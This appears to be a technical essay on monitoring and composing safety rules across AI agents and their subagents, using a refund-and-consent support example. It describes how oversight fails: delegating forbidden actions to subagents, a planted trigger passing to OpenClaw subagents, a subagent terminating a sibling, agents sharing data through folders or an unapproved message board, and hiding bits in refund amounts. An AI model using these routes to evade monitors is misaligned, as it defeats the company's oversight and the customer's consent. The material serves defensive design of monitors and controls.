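The simplest option is to treat the subagent like any other tool. The parent's trace then contains one event, "start subagent", with the subagent's answer as its result. There is no "read" event, so R4 holds. The answer may quote Ada's profile, but a checker that looks only at tool names won't detect that.

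With this representation, an agent can get around any prohibition or limit by delegating. A subagent could refund 5,000 euros without changing R2's total. R3 has the opposite problem, because if a subagent closes the case, the parent's trace contains no "close" and the rule fails even though the case was closed.

Inserting the child's events at the call gives a joined trace of ten events:

| Position | Event | Agent |
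|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | open; approve; refund 300 euros; withdraw consent | parent |
| 4 and 5 | approve; refund 250 euros | parent |
| 6 | start subagent | parent |
| 7 | read profile | child |
| 8 | child's answer returns | parent |
| 9 | close | parent |

The withdrawal is at position 3 and the read at position 7, so R4 fails, as it should.

Inserting a subagent's events at the point where its parent called it gives the correct order only if the parent waits for the subagent to finish. Suppose Ada withdraws consent on Tuesday instead, while a subagent is already working in the background, and the subagent reads her profile a minute later. Inserting all the subagent's events at the call puts the read before the withdrawal, so the trace satisfies R4 even though the read came afterward. Sorting events by time would fix this example, but it requires reliable clocks on every machine involved.

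The child's events can also count toward rules meant for the parent. If the parent must close a case within its next twenty calls, and a subagent's fifteen calls are counted, the parent has only five left.

### Matching calls with returns

Ordinary programs raise the same question, because one procedure can call another, wait for it and continue. Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan introduced CaRet, a logic for describing such programs, in *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns*. Its formulas apply to sequences of events with a link from each call to its return, which computer scientists now call nested words.

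*A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) defines these links for finite traces. A call's matching return is the first later return with equally many calls and returns in between. CaRet has more than one meaning of "next". The global successor of an event is the following event. The abstract successor of a call is its matching return. For any other event, it is the following event, but if the following event is a return, there is no abstract successor.

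Repeating the abstract step from position 0 gives the path 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, which contains the parent's events and leaves out the child's. Writing Fᵃ for "eventually on the abstract path", one can now state two versions of R4:

- G(withdraw → ¬F read) follows every event and fails.
- G(withdraw → ¬Fᵃ read) skips the subagent's run and holds.

Under the second formula, an agent that records a withdrawal must not itself read the profile later in its own run. That is a reasonable rule for a different purpose, but R4 uses the word "nobody", so the company needs the first formula.

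For other rules, skipping is what the company wants. The limit of twenty calls can apply to the parent's own path. A rule can also compare the situation before and after a delegation. If every event records whether the case is open, the rule "a subagent that starts while the case is open must leave it open" becomes

G((start ∧ case_open) → Xᵃ case_open)

where Xᵃ moves from the start of the subagent to its return. Alur and colleagues had conditions of this kind in mind, which ordinary LTL can't express for programs with unlimited nesting. *Logic Column 11* explains that finding the right return means matching the number of calls and returns in between, which, like R1, requires counting without an upper limit. A company that allows at most three levels of subagents avoids the problem. So does a log in which every record carries its parent's identifier, because the software has then already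 done the matching.

CaRet can also follow the chain of callers. According to *CARET analysis of multithreaded programs* (2017), the caller successor of an event is the innermost call that hasn't yet returned. For the read at position 7, that is the start of the subagent at position 6. The company could use this to require that every agent in the chain behind a read have permission to see the profile, so that an agent without permission can't delegate the read to one that has it.

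A formula can also apply to the child's run alone. *First-Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words* (2007) adds a "within" operator that evaluates a formula on one part of a trace. The child's run contains no withdrawal, so R4 holds there. R1 would fail there if the subagent paid a refund for which the parent had already obtained approval. A monitor that restarts with each session makes the same errors, because in both cases the formula is evaluated without the earlier events.

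In a nested word, a call finishes before its caller continues. If the parent starts subagents A and B at the same time and A returns first, the counting definition matches A's start with B's return, because B's call comes after A's in the trace and is still open when A returns. Identifiers would correct the match, but the two subagents' events would still be interleaved in an order that may be accidental.

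### What could the subagent have known?

A partial order puts one event before another only when the first could have affected the second. This is the case if the same agent did both in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are concurrent if no chain connects them in either direction.

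Starting a subagent counts as sending it a message. In the running example, a chain leads from the withdrawal through the parent's later steps to the start of the subagent and its read, so R4 fails. But suppose Ada withdrew consent on the company's website, and the consent register had not yet informed either agent. The withdrawal and the read would then be concurrent, and R4 would hold if it means "nobody reads the profile once news of the withdrawal has reached them".

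*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) builds a logic on this idea. Causal Past Logic (CPL) keeps the operators "previously" (Y) and "since" (S), which refer to earlier events in one participant's own history, and adds @A(φ). This is true if φ held at participant A's latest visible event, meaning the latest one from which a chain of steps leads to the present event. Workflows in ZipperGen, an open-source framework for coordinating agents, use CPL formulas as guards, which determine at run time whether to take a branch or repeat a loop.

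Bollig's main example is a code review. A TestRunner agent tests a proposed change, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. For the tests, the Committer's guard is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The guard requires that, as of the latest TestRunner event the Committer can see, the tests have passed, with no failure or restart after that pass. It also checks that the result is for the version now up for merging, and it has a similar condition for the Security agent.

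Suppose the tests pass and the result reaches the Committer. Another test then fails, but the Committer decides before the message about it arrives. The guard's condition is met, so the merge goes ahead. A monitor that reads one central log sorted by sending time would read the failure first and block the merge.

Both verdicts are useful. The causal one shows that the Committer acted correctly on what it had received, but the company still merged faulty code, as the central log shows. The company should judge compliance with R4 by when Ada withdrew her consent, because she lost the protection she asked for even if no agent had heard from her. It can then use the causal order to help decide whether to fix the subagent or the delivery of consent updates.

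The wording of a guard determines what a child may do before it has received any events from another participant. In CPL, a condition that refers to another participant's data is false if no event of that participant is visible. If the guard is "the register does not show a withdrawal", a child that has received nothing from the register may read the profile. If the guard is @Register.consent = given, the child has to ask the register first. The reply makes the register's latest state visible, so the child can miss a withdrawal only in the short gap between the reply and the read.

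### How the causal monitor works and what it costs

Each participant keeps a counter for every participant, including itself, of how many of that participant's events it can see. For the latest visible event of each participant, it also stores the truth value of every part of the formulas and the values of any variables they mention. Every message carries a copy of these tables. The recipient copies the sender's entries only for participants on which the sender has newer information, so an old message that arrives late can't overwrite newer entries. The recipient then counts the receipt as an event of its own and evaluates the formulas.

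Bollig proves that after each event, the monitor computes the correct value for a formula under the definition of CPL. The proof takes the events in an order compatible with the messages and shows that the tables stay correct at each step. The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked the theorem for an abstract version of the monitor, but not the executable code or the memory bounds. The counters have no upper limit because no monitor with finitely many states can track the newest information in every such system.

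The monitor adds little overhead to the code review. With four participants and a guard of 16 conditions, it takes 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In the largest test, with eight participants and 128 conditions on 128 variables, it took 2 to 3 milliseconds and added 58 kilobytes. With a guard of 16 conditions, message size grows from 1.1 kilobytes for two participants to 17 kilobytes for 32 participants. The times don't include encoding or sending the messages.

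A guard can use facts that the model was never given, because the tables travel separately from the text that agents exchange. Bollig had Codex write workflows in which a value was stored at the first of four participants, while the messages passed along the chain contained only a meaningless token. The last participant's guard still gave the right answer. Similarly, a guard could stop the subagent from reading Ada's profile even if the parent's instructions had left out the withdrawal.

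Developers can easily apply such a formula to the wrong agent's history. In one of six runs, Codex first placed "since" outside the @ operator, so the formula followed the last participant's history instead of the first's. Codex found the error with its own tests. The definitions also fix the set of participants in advance, which limits their use for subagents because many agents start children whenever they need them.

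### Handoffs and missing returns

CaRet treats a handoff as a call without a matching return, so the first agent's abstract path ends there.

Suppose that on Tuesday the support agent hands Ada's case to a complaints agent, which closes it. R3 holds if we check it against every event, but fails if we check it only along the support agent's abstract path. A rule about a case should therefore cover what happens after a handoff, even if it skips the internal steps of subagents that report back.

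When a trace shows a call to a subagent but no return, the parent may have handed off the task, or the subagent may still be working or have crashed. The software has to record at the start whether the subagent is supposed to return an answer, because otherwise a monitor can't tell an overdue subagent from a completed handoff.

Some subagents fit neither pattern. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) distinguishes task-oriented subagents, which do one piece of work and report back, from session-based ones, which keep their own conversation over many turns. If the user can also write to a session-based subagent directly, the resulting events belong to no call by the parent. A trace built only from the parent's calls would omit them, even if it treated each of the parent's messages as a separate call.

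### What a child inherits

If the support agent's subagent has its own monitor, that monitor should start in the state the parent's monitor has reached, here "withdrawn". The subagent's context needs separate treatment because the parent may pass on everything it has, a selection or only a task description. A task description such as "collect background on Ada's case" doesn't mention consent.

Cai and colleagues define these three modes of inheritance and state three conditions, which they call invariants, that an agent framework should preserve:

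- Memory: a child can access at most what its mode allows, which is the parent's full memory, a selected part or nothing.
- Resources: a child can use only the tools and services authorised for its role.
- Termination: an agent can terminate another only if it has that capability and is either the other's direct parent or the main agent.

They tested three open-source frameworks and found violations in all of them.

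| Problem | OpenClaw | Agent Zero and Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Child receives the parent's full memory | yes | no, its starting instructions are narrower |
| Child has tools its role doesn't need | yes | yes, but harder to exploit |
| Later corrections don't reach the child | yes | yes |
| Child can terminate a sibling | yes | no, the session-based subagents this needs don't exist |

In one demonstration, OpenClaw's main agent was told to open a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". It was then told to start a subagent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When the subagent received a message containing "popcorn", the subagent opened the file and reported the contents. A planted instruction could reach every descendant in the same way.

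The test by Cai and colleagues shows only that the subagent inherited the rule. They call this inheritance "live" because the subagent reported text that they had added to the file after it started, but any agent that opens a file sees its current contents. In another demonstration, a session-based subagent that reported the bitcoin price terminated a sibling on instructions it received in a message, although neither had started the other.

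OpenClaw also gives a subagent nearly all the parent's tools, including the command line, and lets it fall back on the parent's login details. If the child uses them to open Ada's profile, the customer database may record the parent as the reader, so the company needs the child's own log to find out who acted.

These are demonstrations without success rates. The team reproduced them with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the framework is mainly responsible.

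### Inherited notes that are out of date

A child that inherits everything gets a copy of what its parent had at one moment. If Ada withdraws consent after the child has started, the parent may learn of it while the child continues with the older information. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log where the parent records updates and revocations. The child checks the log before it acts on anything inherited. Each check adds a message to the partial order, which can make the withdrawal visible to the child. They argue that the log would have prevented a related failure with a shared file, but give no measurements.

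Even if the correction reaches the child, the old information may mislead it. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026), a preprint from PayPal, measures this effect on tasks with four possible answers. In one, the child sees a list of expenses and has to name the largest category. A correct note reads "Dining leads", while an outdated one reads "Groceries is highest", which was true before the last entries came in. The child can always work out the answer from the list.

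They compare three ways of starting the child: with the list alone, with the list and the correct note, and with the list, the correct note and 1 to 32 copies of the outdated note. The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on two kinds of task, adding amounts and counting items. Changes are in percentage points relative to the list alone.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, list alone | Change with correct note | Change with correct note and 32 outdated copies | Outdated answer chosen |
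|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | +29 | 0 | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | +31 | −19 | 51% |
| 4 billion | 82% | +18 | +15 | 3% |
| 8 billion | 85% | +15 | +13 | 2% |
| 14 billion | 80% | +20 | +20 | 0% |

Only the 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse with the full inheritance than with no notes. This is the "danger band" in the paper's title. The smallest model also followed the outdated note often, but it gained about as much from the correct note as it lost from the outdated one. Harmless filler of the same length improved the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, so the added length doesn't explain its loss.

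Thirty-two copies is an unrealistic number, and with a single copy the 1.7-billion model still gained 24 points. In a more realistic test, a parent wrote its own conclusion, then corrected it after receiving more data, and the child inherited both notes. Even one copy of the outdated note now lowered the 1.7-billion model's accuracy, and 32 copies lowered it by 43 points. The 4- and 8-billion models showed no significant loss. In a smaller test, the harm disappeared when the outdated copies came before the correct note instead of after it.

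The larger models avoided the outdated answer only because the correct note was there too. When Hu and Ramachandran removed that note, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose the outdated answer in 90% and 94% of cases, although the list still contained the right answer. A subagent that starts before Ada withdraws her consent is in a similar position, because it inherits "the customer has consented" without a correction. It also has no list to help it work out what she wants now.

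Passing on only the correct note beat full inheritance by 21 points on these tasks, and by 10 and 7 points on two existing question-answering datasets. These gains are an upper bound, because the researchers knew which note was correct and a parent may not. On the two datasets, no model did significantly worse with full inheritance than with a fresh start. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how models much larger than that behave. The tasks tested only the child's answers and didn't test whether it follows rules.

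For the support agent, the parent's software should by default select what the subagent needs, rather than pass on everything or only a task description. As with compaction and stored memory, that includes the exact standing rules and a fresh check of the consent register.

### When the parent ends first

An operator may stop the parent, or its process may crash, while a subagent is still working in the background. Suppose this happens at noon on Tuesday and the orphaned subagent reads Ada's profile five minutes later. If the trace closes when the parent ends, R4 holds and the read belongs to no trace.

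The trace of a delegated task should therefore stay open until every descendant has ended. A monitor can keep a count that goes up by one when an agent starts and down by one when an agent ends, and close the trace when the count reaches zero. This works only if every agent's end produces an event. The requirement is

G(start(c) → F end(c))

for every child c. It has the same form as R3, so it too needs a deadline. One common engineering solution is a lease, a permission to work that expires unless somebody renews it. If only a running parent can renew the lease, an orphaned child loses its access to tools after a known time.

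A lease also helps when the parent restarts. If the restarted parent finds no result from the first subagent, it may start a second one for the same task while the first is still active. Both could then pay the same refund. The parent can prevent this overlap by waiting for the first subagent's lease to expire, but it must still check whether that subagent had already paid.

Stopping an orphan directly requires somebody with the authority to do so. Under the termination condition of Cai and colleagues, only the main agent can stop a subagent whose direct parent has gone. If the main agent has gone too, the surrounding software or a person needs that power. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an organisation can reach all the agents when they are its own, but not when agents from several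 organisations share an environment. If the subagent runs at another company, stopping it may require an agreement made in advance.

The termination condition is itself mostly a rule about order:

G(terminate(a, b) → (a = main ∨ O start(a, b)))

Here a and b are agents, and O means "once". The rule would have flagged the bitcoin subagent that stopped its sibling. Like R1, it depends on an earlier event, so it raises a false alarm if the parent started the child in a session that the trace doesn't include.

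### What the child should report upward

A parent's monitor doesn't always need the child's full log. Kaptein and colleagues treat delegation as a single step that contains its own path, and ask what information from that path should reach the parent. They suggest passing up at least the highest sensitivity of any data the child accessed and any information barriers it touched. If a subagent has read confidential deal documents, the parent's monitor can then block an email to the trading department, even if the subagent's answer looks harmless.

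This minimum isn't enough for R1 to R4. "Personal data accessed" doesn't show whether the subagent read the profile or only an address, and it contains no refund total. The child's report has to show how its run changes the state of each rule's monitor:

| Rule | Sufficient report |
|---|---|
| R1 | number of approvals the child needed from outside, and number of unused approvals it leaves |
| R2 | total refunded |
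| R3, for one case | whether the child's last relevant event was an opening or a closing, if there was one |
| R4 | whether the child read the profile, whether it recorded a withdrawal, and whether a read came after a withdrawal |

For R1, a subagent that pays a refund and then obtains two approvals reports that it needed one approval at the start and left two unused. The parent's monitor rejects the run if no unused approval was available when the subagent started. For R4, a subagent's run can have only five effects: no change, a read, a withdrawal, a read followed by a withdrawal, or a read after a withdrawal. The last breaks the rule whatever the parent did. On Tuesday, the report "read" is enough to move the parent's monitor from "withdrawn" to "failed".

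These reports are enough only if the parent waits. If Ada's withdrawal arrives while the subagent is working, "read" doesn't show whether the read came before or after it, so the report also needs times or the counters that CPL attaches to messages. Monitoring software should produce the report, because a subagent's own summary may leave out the read. A report that arrives at the end is too late to block the read. To do that, the subagent's monitor needs the parent's state at the start and any later changes.

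Kaptein and colleagues regard the rest as unsettled, including whether a child's violations should add to the parent's score and how they should count toward the organisation's overall limit on risk. If the parent's instructions to the subagent left out the withdrawal, blaming only the subagent would hide the cause. Blaming both agents would record two violations for a single reading of Ada's profile.

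## Can a delegated run be shown safe from guarantees about its parts?

A company can judge a chain of delegated runs from its parts by combining short reports of how each subagent's run changes the monitor's state. It can also rule out some violations in advance if it knows which reports each part could produce.

### Runs in sequence

R4's monitor ("nobody reads the profile after the customer has withdrawn consent") has the states "not withdrawn", "withdrawn" and "violated". The five possible effects of a subagent's run change them as follows:

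| What the child does | Starting from "not withdrawn" | Starting from "withdrawn" |
|---|---|---|
| neither reads nor records a withdrawal | not withdrawn | withdrawn |
| reads | not withdrawn | violated |
| records a withdrawal | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| reads, then records a withdrawal | withdrawn | violated |
| reads after recording a withdrawal | violated | violated |

Each row is a map from the state before the run to the state after it, and "violated" always maps to "violated". If f is the map of one run and g the map of the next, the map of the two runs together is g∘f, which applies f and then g. Carrying a monitor's state from one session to the next means applying one such map to one known state. A child can report its whole map before anyone has worked out the starting state.

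The maps also combine in any grouping, so a subagent that has three subagents can merge their maps with its own and pass a single row of the table up to its parent.

A child's report has to contain more than a monitor needs to store. At the start of a case, a monitor doesn't need to store the fact that somebody read the profile, because the reading doesn't restrict anything that follows. But a child must report it, because the reading is a violation if the customer had withdrawn consent before the child started. In general, if two runs have different maps on the smallest automaton for a rule, some earlier history and later continuation give them different verdicts, so an adequate report must distinguish them.

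An automaton with n states allows up to nⁿ maps, but usually far fewer occur. R4 has only 5 of a possible 27. For R2, the 500-euro limit, the map depends only on the total the child refunds, so there are just 502 maps if refunds are in whole euros.

Before a run starts, the parent can determine only which maps are possible. A child without access to the profile can produce only the first and third rows. Neither changes another state to "violated", so the parent can start this child at any time. A child that can read the profile but can't record a withdrawal produces the first or second row, and is safe only while consent stands. To check a whole plan, the company starts with the current state, applies every possible map of the first child, then does the same for each later child in turn. If "violated" never appears, no sequence of runs within these limits can break R4.

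### Why parallel runs are harder

If two children run in parallel, their maps don't show whether one child's reading came before or after the other's withdrawal.

Trying both orders of the complete runs can also miss violations. Suppose two children each obtain an approval and then pay a refund, under the stricter version of R1, which requires an approval since the last refund. The rule holds if one child finishes before the other starts, whichever goes first. But if they run at the same time, the events can come in the order approve, approve, refund, refund, which breaks the rule because there is no approval between the two refunds.

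Two children with ten events each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but a checker with both event lists doesn't have to try them all. It can record which monitor states are possible at each combination of positions in the two lists, and there are only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. If messages between the children put some events in a fixed order, even fewer combinations remain. The checker can't do this from the maps alone, because they don't contain the event lists.

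The maps are enough when the order of the two children's events doesn't matter. If swapping an event of one child with an event of the other never changes the resulting state, repeated swaps can turn every interleaving into "first child, then second child". This holds for refunds under R2, because addition gives the same total in any order. It also holds for two children that only read the profile. A company could therefore let several subagents read profiles at once, as long as none of them records withdrawals and no withdrawal can arrive from elsewhere.

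### Contracts and the missing part

Assume-guarantee contracts, like those in ContrAgent, can also divide a rule among parts that don't exist yet. In the preprint *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) use such contracts to delegate the design of a robot's control program to a language model. This differs from delegating a run to a subagent, but their definitions are about sets of possible behaviors, so they also apply to sets of traces.

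A contract is a pair (A, G). A is the set of behaviors in which the surroundings do what the component may assume, and G is the set of behaviors that the component's guarantee permits. Damera and colleagues use "saturated" contracts, in which G includes everything outside A. A component therefore owes nothing once its assumption has failed. With ¬ for "all behaviors not in", the main definitions are:

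- Refinement: C₁ ≼ C₂ if A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂. A component that satisfies C₁ works in at least as many surroundings and guarantees at least as much, so it can replace one built for C₂.
- Composition: C₁ ⊗ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂). Both guarantees hold together. The surroundings must meet both assumptions, except in behaviors that the guarantees already rule out.
- Quotient: C₁/C₂ = (A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂)). If C₁ is the contract for the whole system and C₂ covers the existing parts, this is the contract for the missing part.

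By a known theorem, a contract C for the missing part, combined with the contract C₂ for the existing part, meets the whole system's contract C₁ exactly when C refines the quotient (C₂ ⊗ C ≼ C₁ if and only if C ≼ C₁/C₂). The quotient is therefore the most permissive contract for the missing part that still ensures the whole system complies.

For R2, let p be the parent's refunds and c the child's. The system must guarantee p + c ≤ 500 without any assumption. The parent has already refunded 300 euros and guarantees that it will refund nothing more, so p = 300. The quotient then assumes p = 300 and guarantees p + c ≤ 500 under that assumption, so the child may refund at most 200 euros.

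If the parent guaranteed only p ≤ 300, the quotient would let the child refund 400 euros in a run where the parent refunds 100. But a child that can't see the parent's total has to stay within 200. Damera and colleagues account for this by strengthening the quotient into a "dispatched requirement", which mentions only what the component can observe and what the other parts guarantee.

If the parent starts two children and computes each one's contract from its own refunds alone, combined refunds can reach 700 euros, as they can when two sessions load the same total. The company has to set one child's allowance first and count that child among the existing parts when it computes the other's. If one child gets 120 euros, the other gets 80. Any division of the 200 euros works, but none is the most permissive, because a larger share for one child leaves less for the other.

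### What a task description leaves out

The quotient's guarantee contains A₂, the assumptions of the existing parts. In Damera and colleagues' example, a warehouse robot must reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker who crosses its path. The program that locates the worker is accurate only while the robot turns slowly, so the quotient includes a limit on turning speed that isn't in the instruction "reach the dock and keep your distance".

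The same can happen to the support agent. Suppose the refund register guarantees a correct total for the customer Ada if every refund includes her customer number. The quotient then requires the child to refund at most 200 euros and to enter the number. If the task description gives only the limit, a child can refund 200 euros without the number and still comply with it. The register still shows 300 euros, so the next child can refund another 200.

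Damera and colleagues prove that a contract without the neighbours' assumptions can admit components that break the system, and that no test with ideal stand-ins for the neighbours can tell every such component from a sound one. For the support agent, a simulated register that is always right would hide the problem, but a test that also checks each refund for a customer number would catch children that leave it out.

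The quotient can also require something impossible, because it describes sets of complete behaviors without accounting for what a component can know while it runs. For example, "Pay the refund on Monday only if Ada doesn't withdraw consent on Tuesday" describes a valid set of traces, but an agent deciding on Monday whether to pay would have to guess what Ada will do on Tuesday.

A language model may violate a contract even if the contract is correct. Damera and colleagues rely on test runs of their robot in a simulator. If N independent test runs contain no violation, then with confidence 1 − β the probability of a violation per run is at most 1 − β^(1/N). A control program they wrote themselves passed all 30 of its simulated runs. At 95% confidence, its probability of a violation could still be as high as 9.5% per run.

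### When each part relies on the other

Suppose children A and B each guarantee to refund at most 100 euros, provided that the other does the same. If both refund 150 euros, neither has violated its contract, because the other broke the assumption, although R2's total is now 600. Under the definition of composition, the joint guarantee therefore permits every behavior in which both children keep to the limit or both exceed it.

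Such circular reasoning becomes sound if each guarantee covers one more event than its assumption. A must stay within its limit at its next event if B has stayed within its own at all earlier events, and B must do the same if A has. Suppose A paid the first refund that put either child over its limit. B had complied at every earlier event, so A broke its contract. Therefore, if both children keep their contracts, no refund can put either of them over its limit.

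This argument works only if a violation has a first moment, so it covers limits and prohibitions such as R2 and R4 but not R3 ("every opened case is later closed"). Suppose A must close the case if B eventually archives the letters, and B must archive them if A eventually closes the case. If neither acts, both have kept their guarantees, but the case stays open. Giving both the same deadline doesn't help, because one of them must be required to act first, whatever the other does. For example, A closes the case by noon, and B archives the letters by evening if A did so.

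Blame also depends on when an assumption fails. Suppose a child's contract limits its refunds to 200 euros, assuming the parent pays nothing more. The child refunds 250 euros at noon, and the parent pays another 10 at one o'clock. On the finished trace the child's assumption is false, so its contract counts as kept. Damera and colleagues avoid this by counting a failure against a component if its assumption had held up to that moment. The child is then responsible for its breach at noon, whatever the parent does later. They record a separate verdict if an assumption and a guarantee fail at the same moment.

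### Permissions that narrow from parent to child

The software that runs the agents can enforce some limits without relying on the child's behavior. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Amazon, describes a system for running agents. The system is written in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant, and keeps agents' work, messages and permissions in the version-control system Git. An agent's "grant" lists what it may do, such as which websites it may reach and which Git branches it may change. When a parent starts a child, L3M refuses any request for a grant wider than the parent's.

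A descendant, even a direct child of the root (the first agent in the tree), can have a permission missing from the root's stored grant. Every agent may use its own branches, but its stored grant doesn't list them. If a child receives access to the root's branches, the child's grant contains an entry that the root's stored grant lacks. L3M's code includes an example of this.

The correct theorem adds the missing entries, so that a descendant's grant lies within the root's grant plus each ancestor's own branches and mail permissions. If the root starts a worker and the worker starts a helper, the helper's grant lies within the root's stored grant plus the root's and the worker's own branches and mail permissions.

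The theorem doesn't show that a child always has fewer permissions than its direct parent, because a grandparent can later give the child a new grant, and L3M compares that grant with the grandparent's own. The theorem also stops applying once a person changes a grant within the tree. Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of individual checks and don't claim a theorem about the safety of a whole session.

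Such permissions are a strong protection for R4. If the subagent has no permission to read the profile by any route, it can't break the rule, whatever its model does. But a permission defines what an agent may do now, whereas R4 depends on an earlier event. So when Ada withdraws consent, the company has to remove the permission from every descendant that is still running.

L3M also divides budgets, counted in model calls. A parent lends each child part of its budget, and L3M refuses loans larger than what is left. When the parent makes several loans at once, the children's limits plus the parent's remainder never exceed the parent's original limit. The same scheme would suit R2. From the remaining 200 euros, the parent could lend 100 and 50 and keep 50. The formal proof covers only one batch of loans. Extending it to a full run would require showing that later loans and returns preserve the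 bound. For example, if a child ended while a refund was still being processed, the parent would have to wait before lending that money again.

### Guarantees that hold most of the time

For many rules, a company may know only how often a subagent complies. Suppose three subagents work in a chain, each keeps its contract in 95% of runs, and nothing goes wrong in the handoffs. If their failures are independent, all three comply in 0.95³ = 85.7% of runs. If the company doesn't know how the failures are related, the figure can range from 85% to 95%. It is 85% if no two subagents ever fail in the same run, and 95% if all three always fail together.

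For m parts with success rates p₁ to pₘ, the probability that all succeed lies between

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) and the smallest pᵢ.

The lower bound soon becomes useless. With twenty subagents at 95% it is zero, while multiplying the rates gives 36%.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, tested whether agents fail independently. Two agents handled retail and finance tasks one after the other, and a program checked each agent's result against fixed rules. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model, another model from the same vendor, or a model from a different vendor, with 6,000 tasks for each combination.

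| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| Different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Some of this overlap could be because the second agent worked from the first one's faulty output. But failures were also strongly related in two other set-ups where the agents never saw each other's work.

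Using a different model weakened the relation. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent further difference. The replacement models differed in ability, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of ability.

Related failures help in a chain where every part must comply, because they are concentrated in fewer runs. When both agents ran on the same model, both succeeded in 59.7% of tasks, whereas multiplying their success rates gives only 38.1%. Multiplying is dangerous when one agent is meant to catch the other's mistakes. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 14.6% of tasks, but both failed in more than a third. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent it reviews therefore adds much less safety than their separate failure rates imply.

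One can measure how often agents succeed together, rather than assume that their successes are independent or assume nothing about how they are related. Bhardwaj and colleagues compute the lowest overall success rate consistent with such measurements. In a test with four agents and 717 tasks, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. Measurements of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of about 25%, and adding groups of three raised it to 41%. Such a bound holds only for the same kinds of task, model versions and arrangement of agents. It also applies to an average over ordinary tasks, so it gives little protection against an attacker who can look for cases where all the agents fail.

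### Channels that nobody declared

These guarantees cover only the kinds of interaction that someone included in the model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents communicated through an unapproved message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the summary of the findings in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

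If isolation turns out not to hold, a proof that assumes it is still valid but no longer applies to the running system. Under a saturated contract, an agent whose assumption has failed satisfies the contract whatever it does.

A shared folder is enough to let subagents violate R4 undetected. One subagent can save a copy of Ada's profile there before she withdraws consent, and another can open it afterwards, much as an agent can reuse a saved description of her. Neither subagent's report shows a forbidden reading, so combining the two reports gives "withdrawn" instead of "violated".

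One reply is to force everything an agent does through channels that the company controls. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), also a preprint, places the agent in a sandbox called the Airlock, where the contract's tools are its only connection to the outside. With each tool call, the agent has to supply a formal proof that the call respects the contract, and the Airlock executes the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, an agent arranges a trip with a budget of 2,000 euros and may send the customer's passport only to the consulate. When an email tells it to send the passport elsewhere, no valid proof exists, so the Airlock blocks the call without having to recognise the email as an attack.

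Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold for every agent, including a malicious one, provided that the sandbox isolates the agent and the descriptions of what the tools do are correct. This is an improvement because it replaces an assumption about the agent with one about a program that outsiders can inspect, although the isolation can still fail. Their construction covers only one agent under one contract, so it doesn't yet show how to divide a rule among several child agents.

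Permitted channels can also carry hidden messages. A child that may refund any whole number of euros from 0 to 200 can convey between 7 and 8 bits through the amount it chooses. Eisenach and colleagues reduce this risk by restricting what a child can return. In one of their examples, a subagent without permissions reads an untrusted web page and may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Even if the page manipulates the subagent, the answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per call. The limit fails if the timing of the answer also carries information, and many calls can add up to a longer message. The appendix to their paper outlines a way to meter all information that enters or leaves an agent. This limits leaks only if the meter covers every channel, and the published version of L3M doesn't include the meter.

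The other reply is to check the assumptions while the agents run. ContrAgent already gives a separate verdict on each contract's assumption, and Damera and colleagues check theirs at every time step. But their simulator has a complete record of the robot's and the worker's true positions. A company has no complete record of the ways its agents might communicate, and it can't monitor a channel that nobody knows about.

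The company can look for signs of information passing between children, for example by placing a different random code in each child's context and searching the other children's tool calls for it. The children aren't isolated if a code turns up in another child's calls, but they may still have exchanged something else if none does.

Once a monitor finds an undeclared channel, the parent can no longer combine the children's reports as if they had worked separately. For R4, the parent should treat every child that could use the channel as having had access to the profile, and stop those children if Ada has withdrawn consent. Stopping them prevents further use of her data, but the company also has to check the original logs to find out which earlier verdicts relied on the children being isolated.
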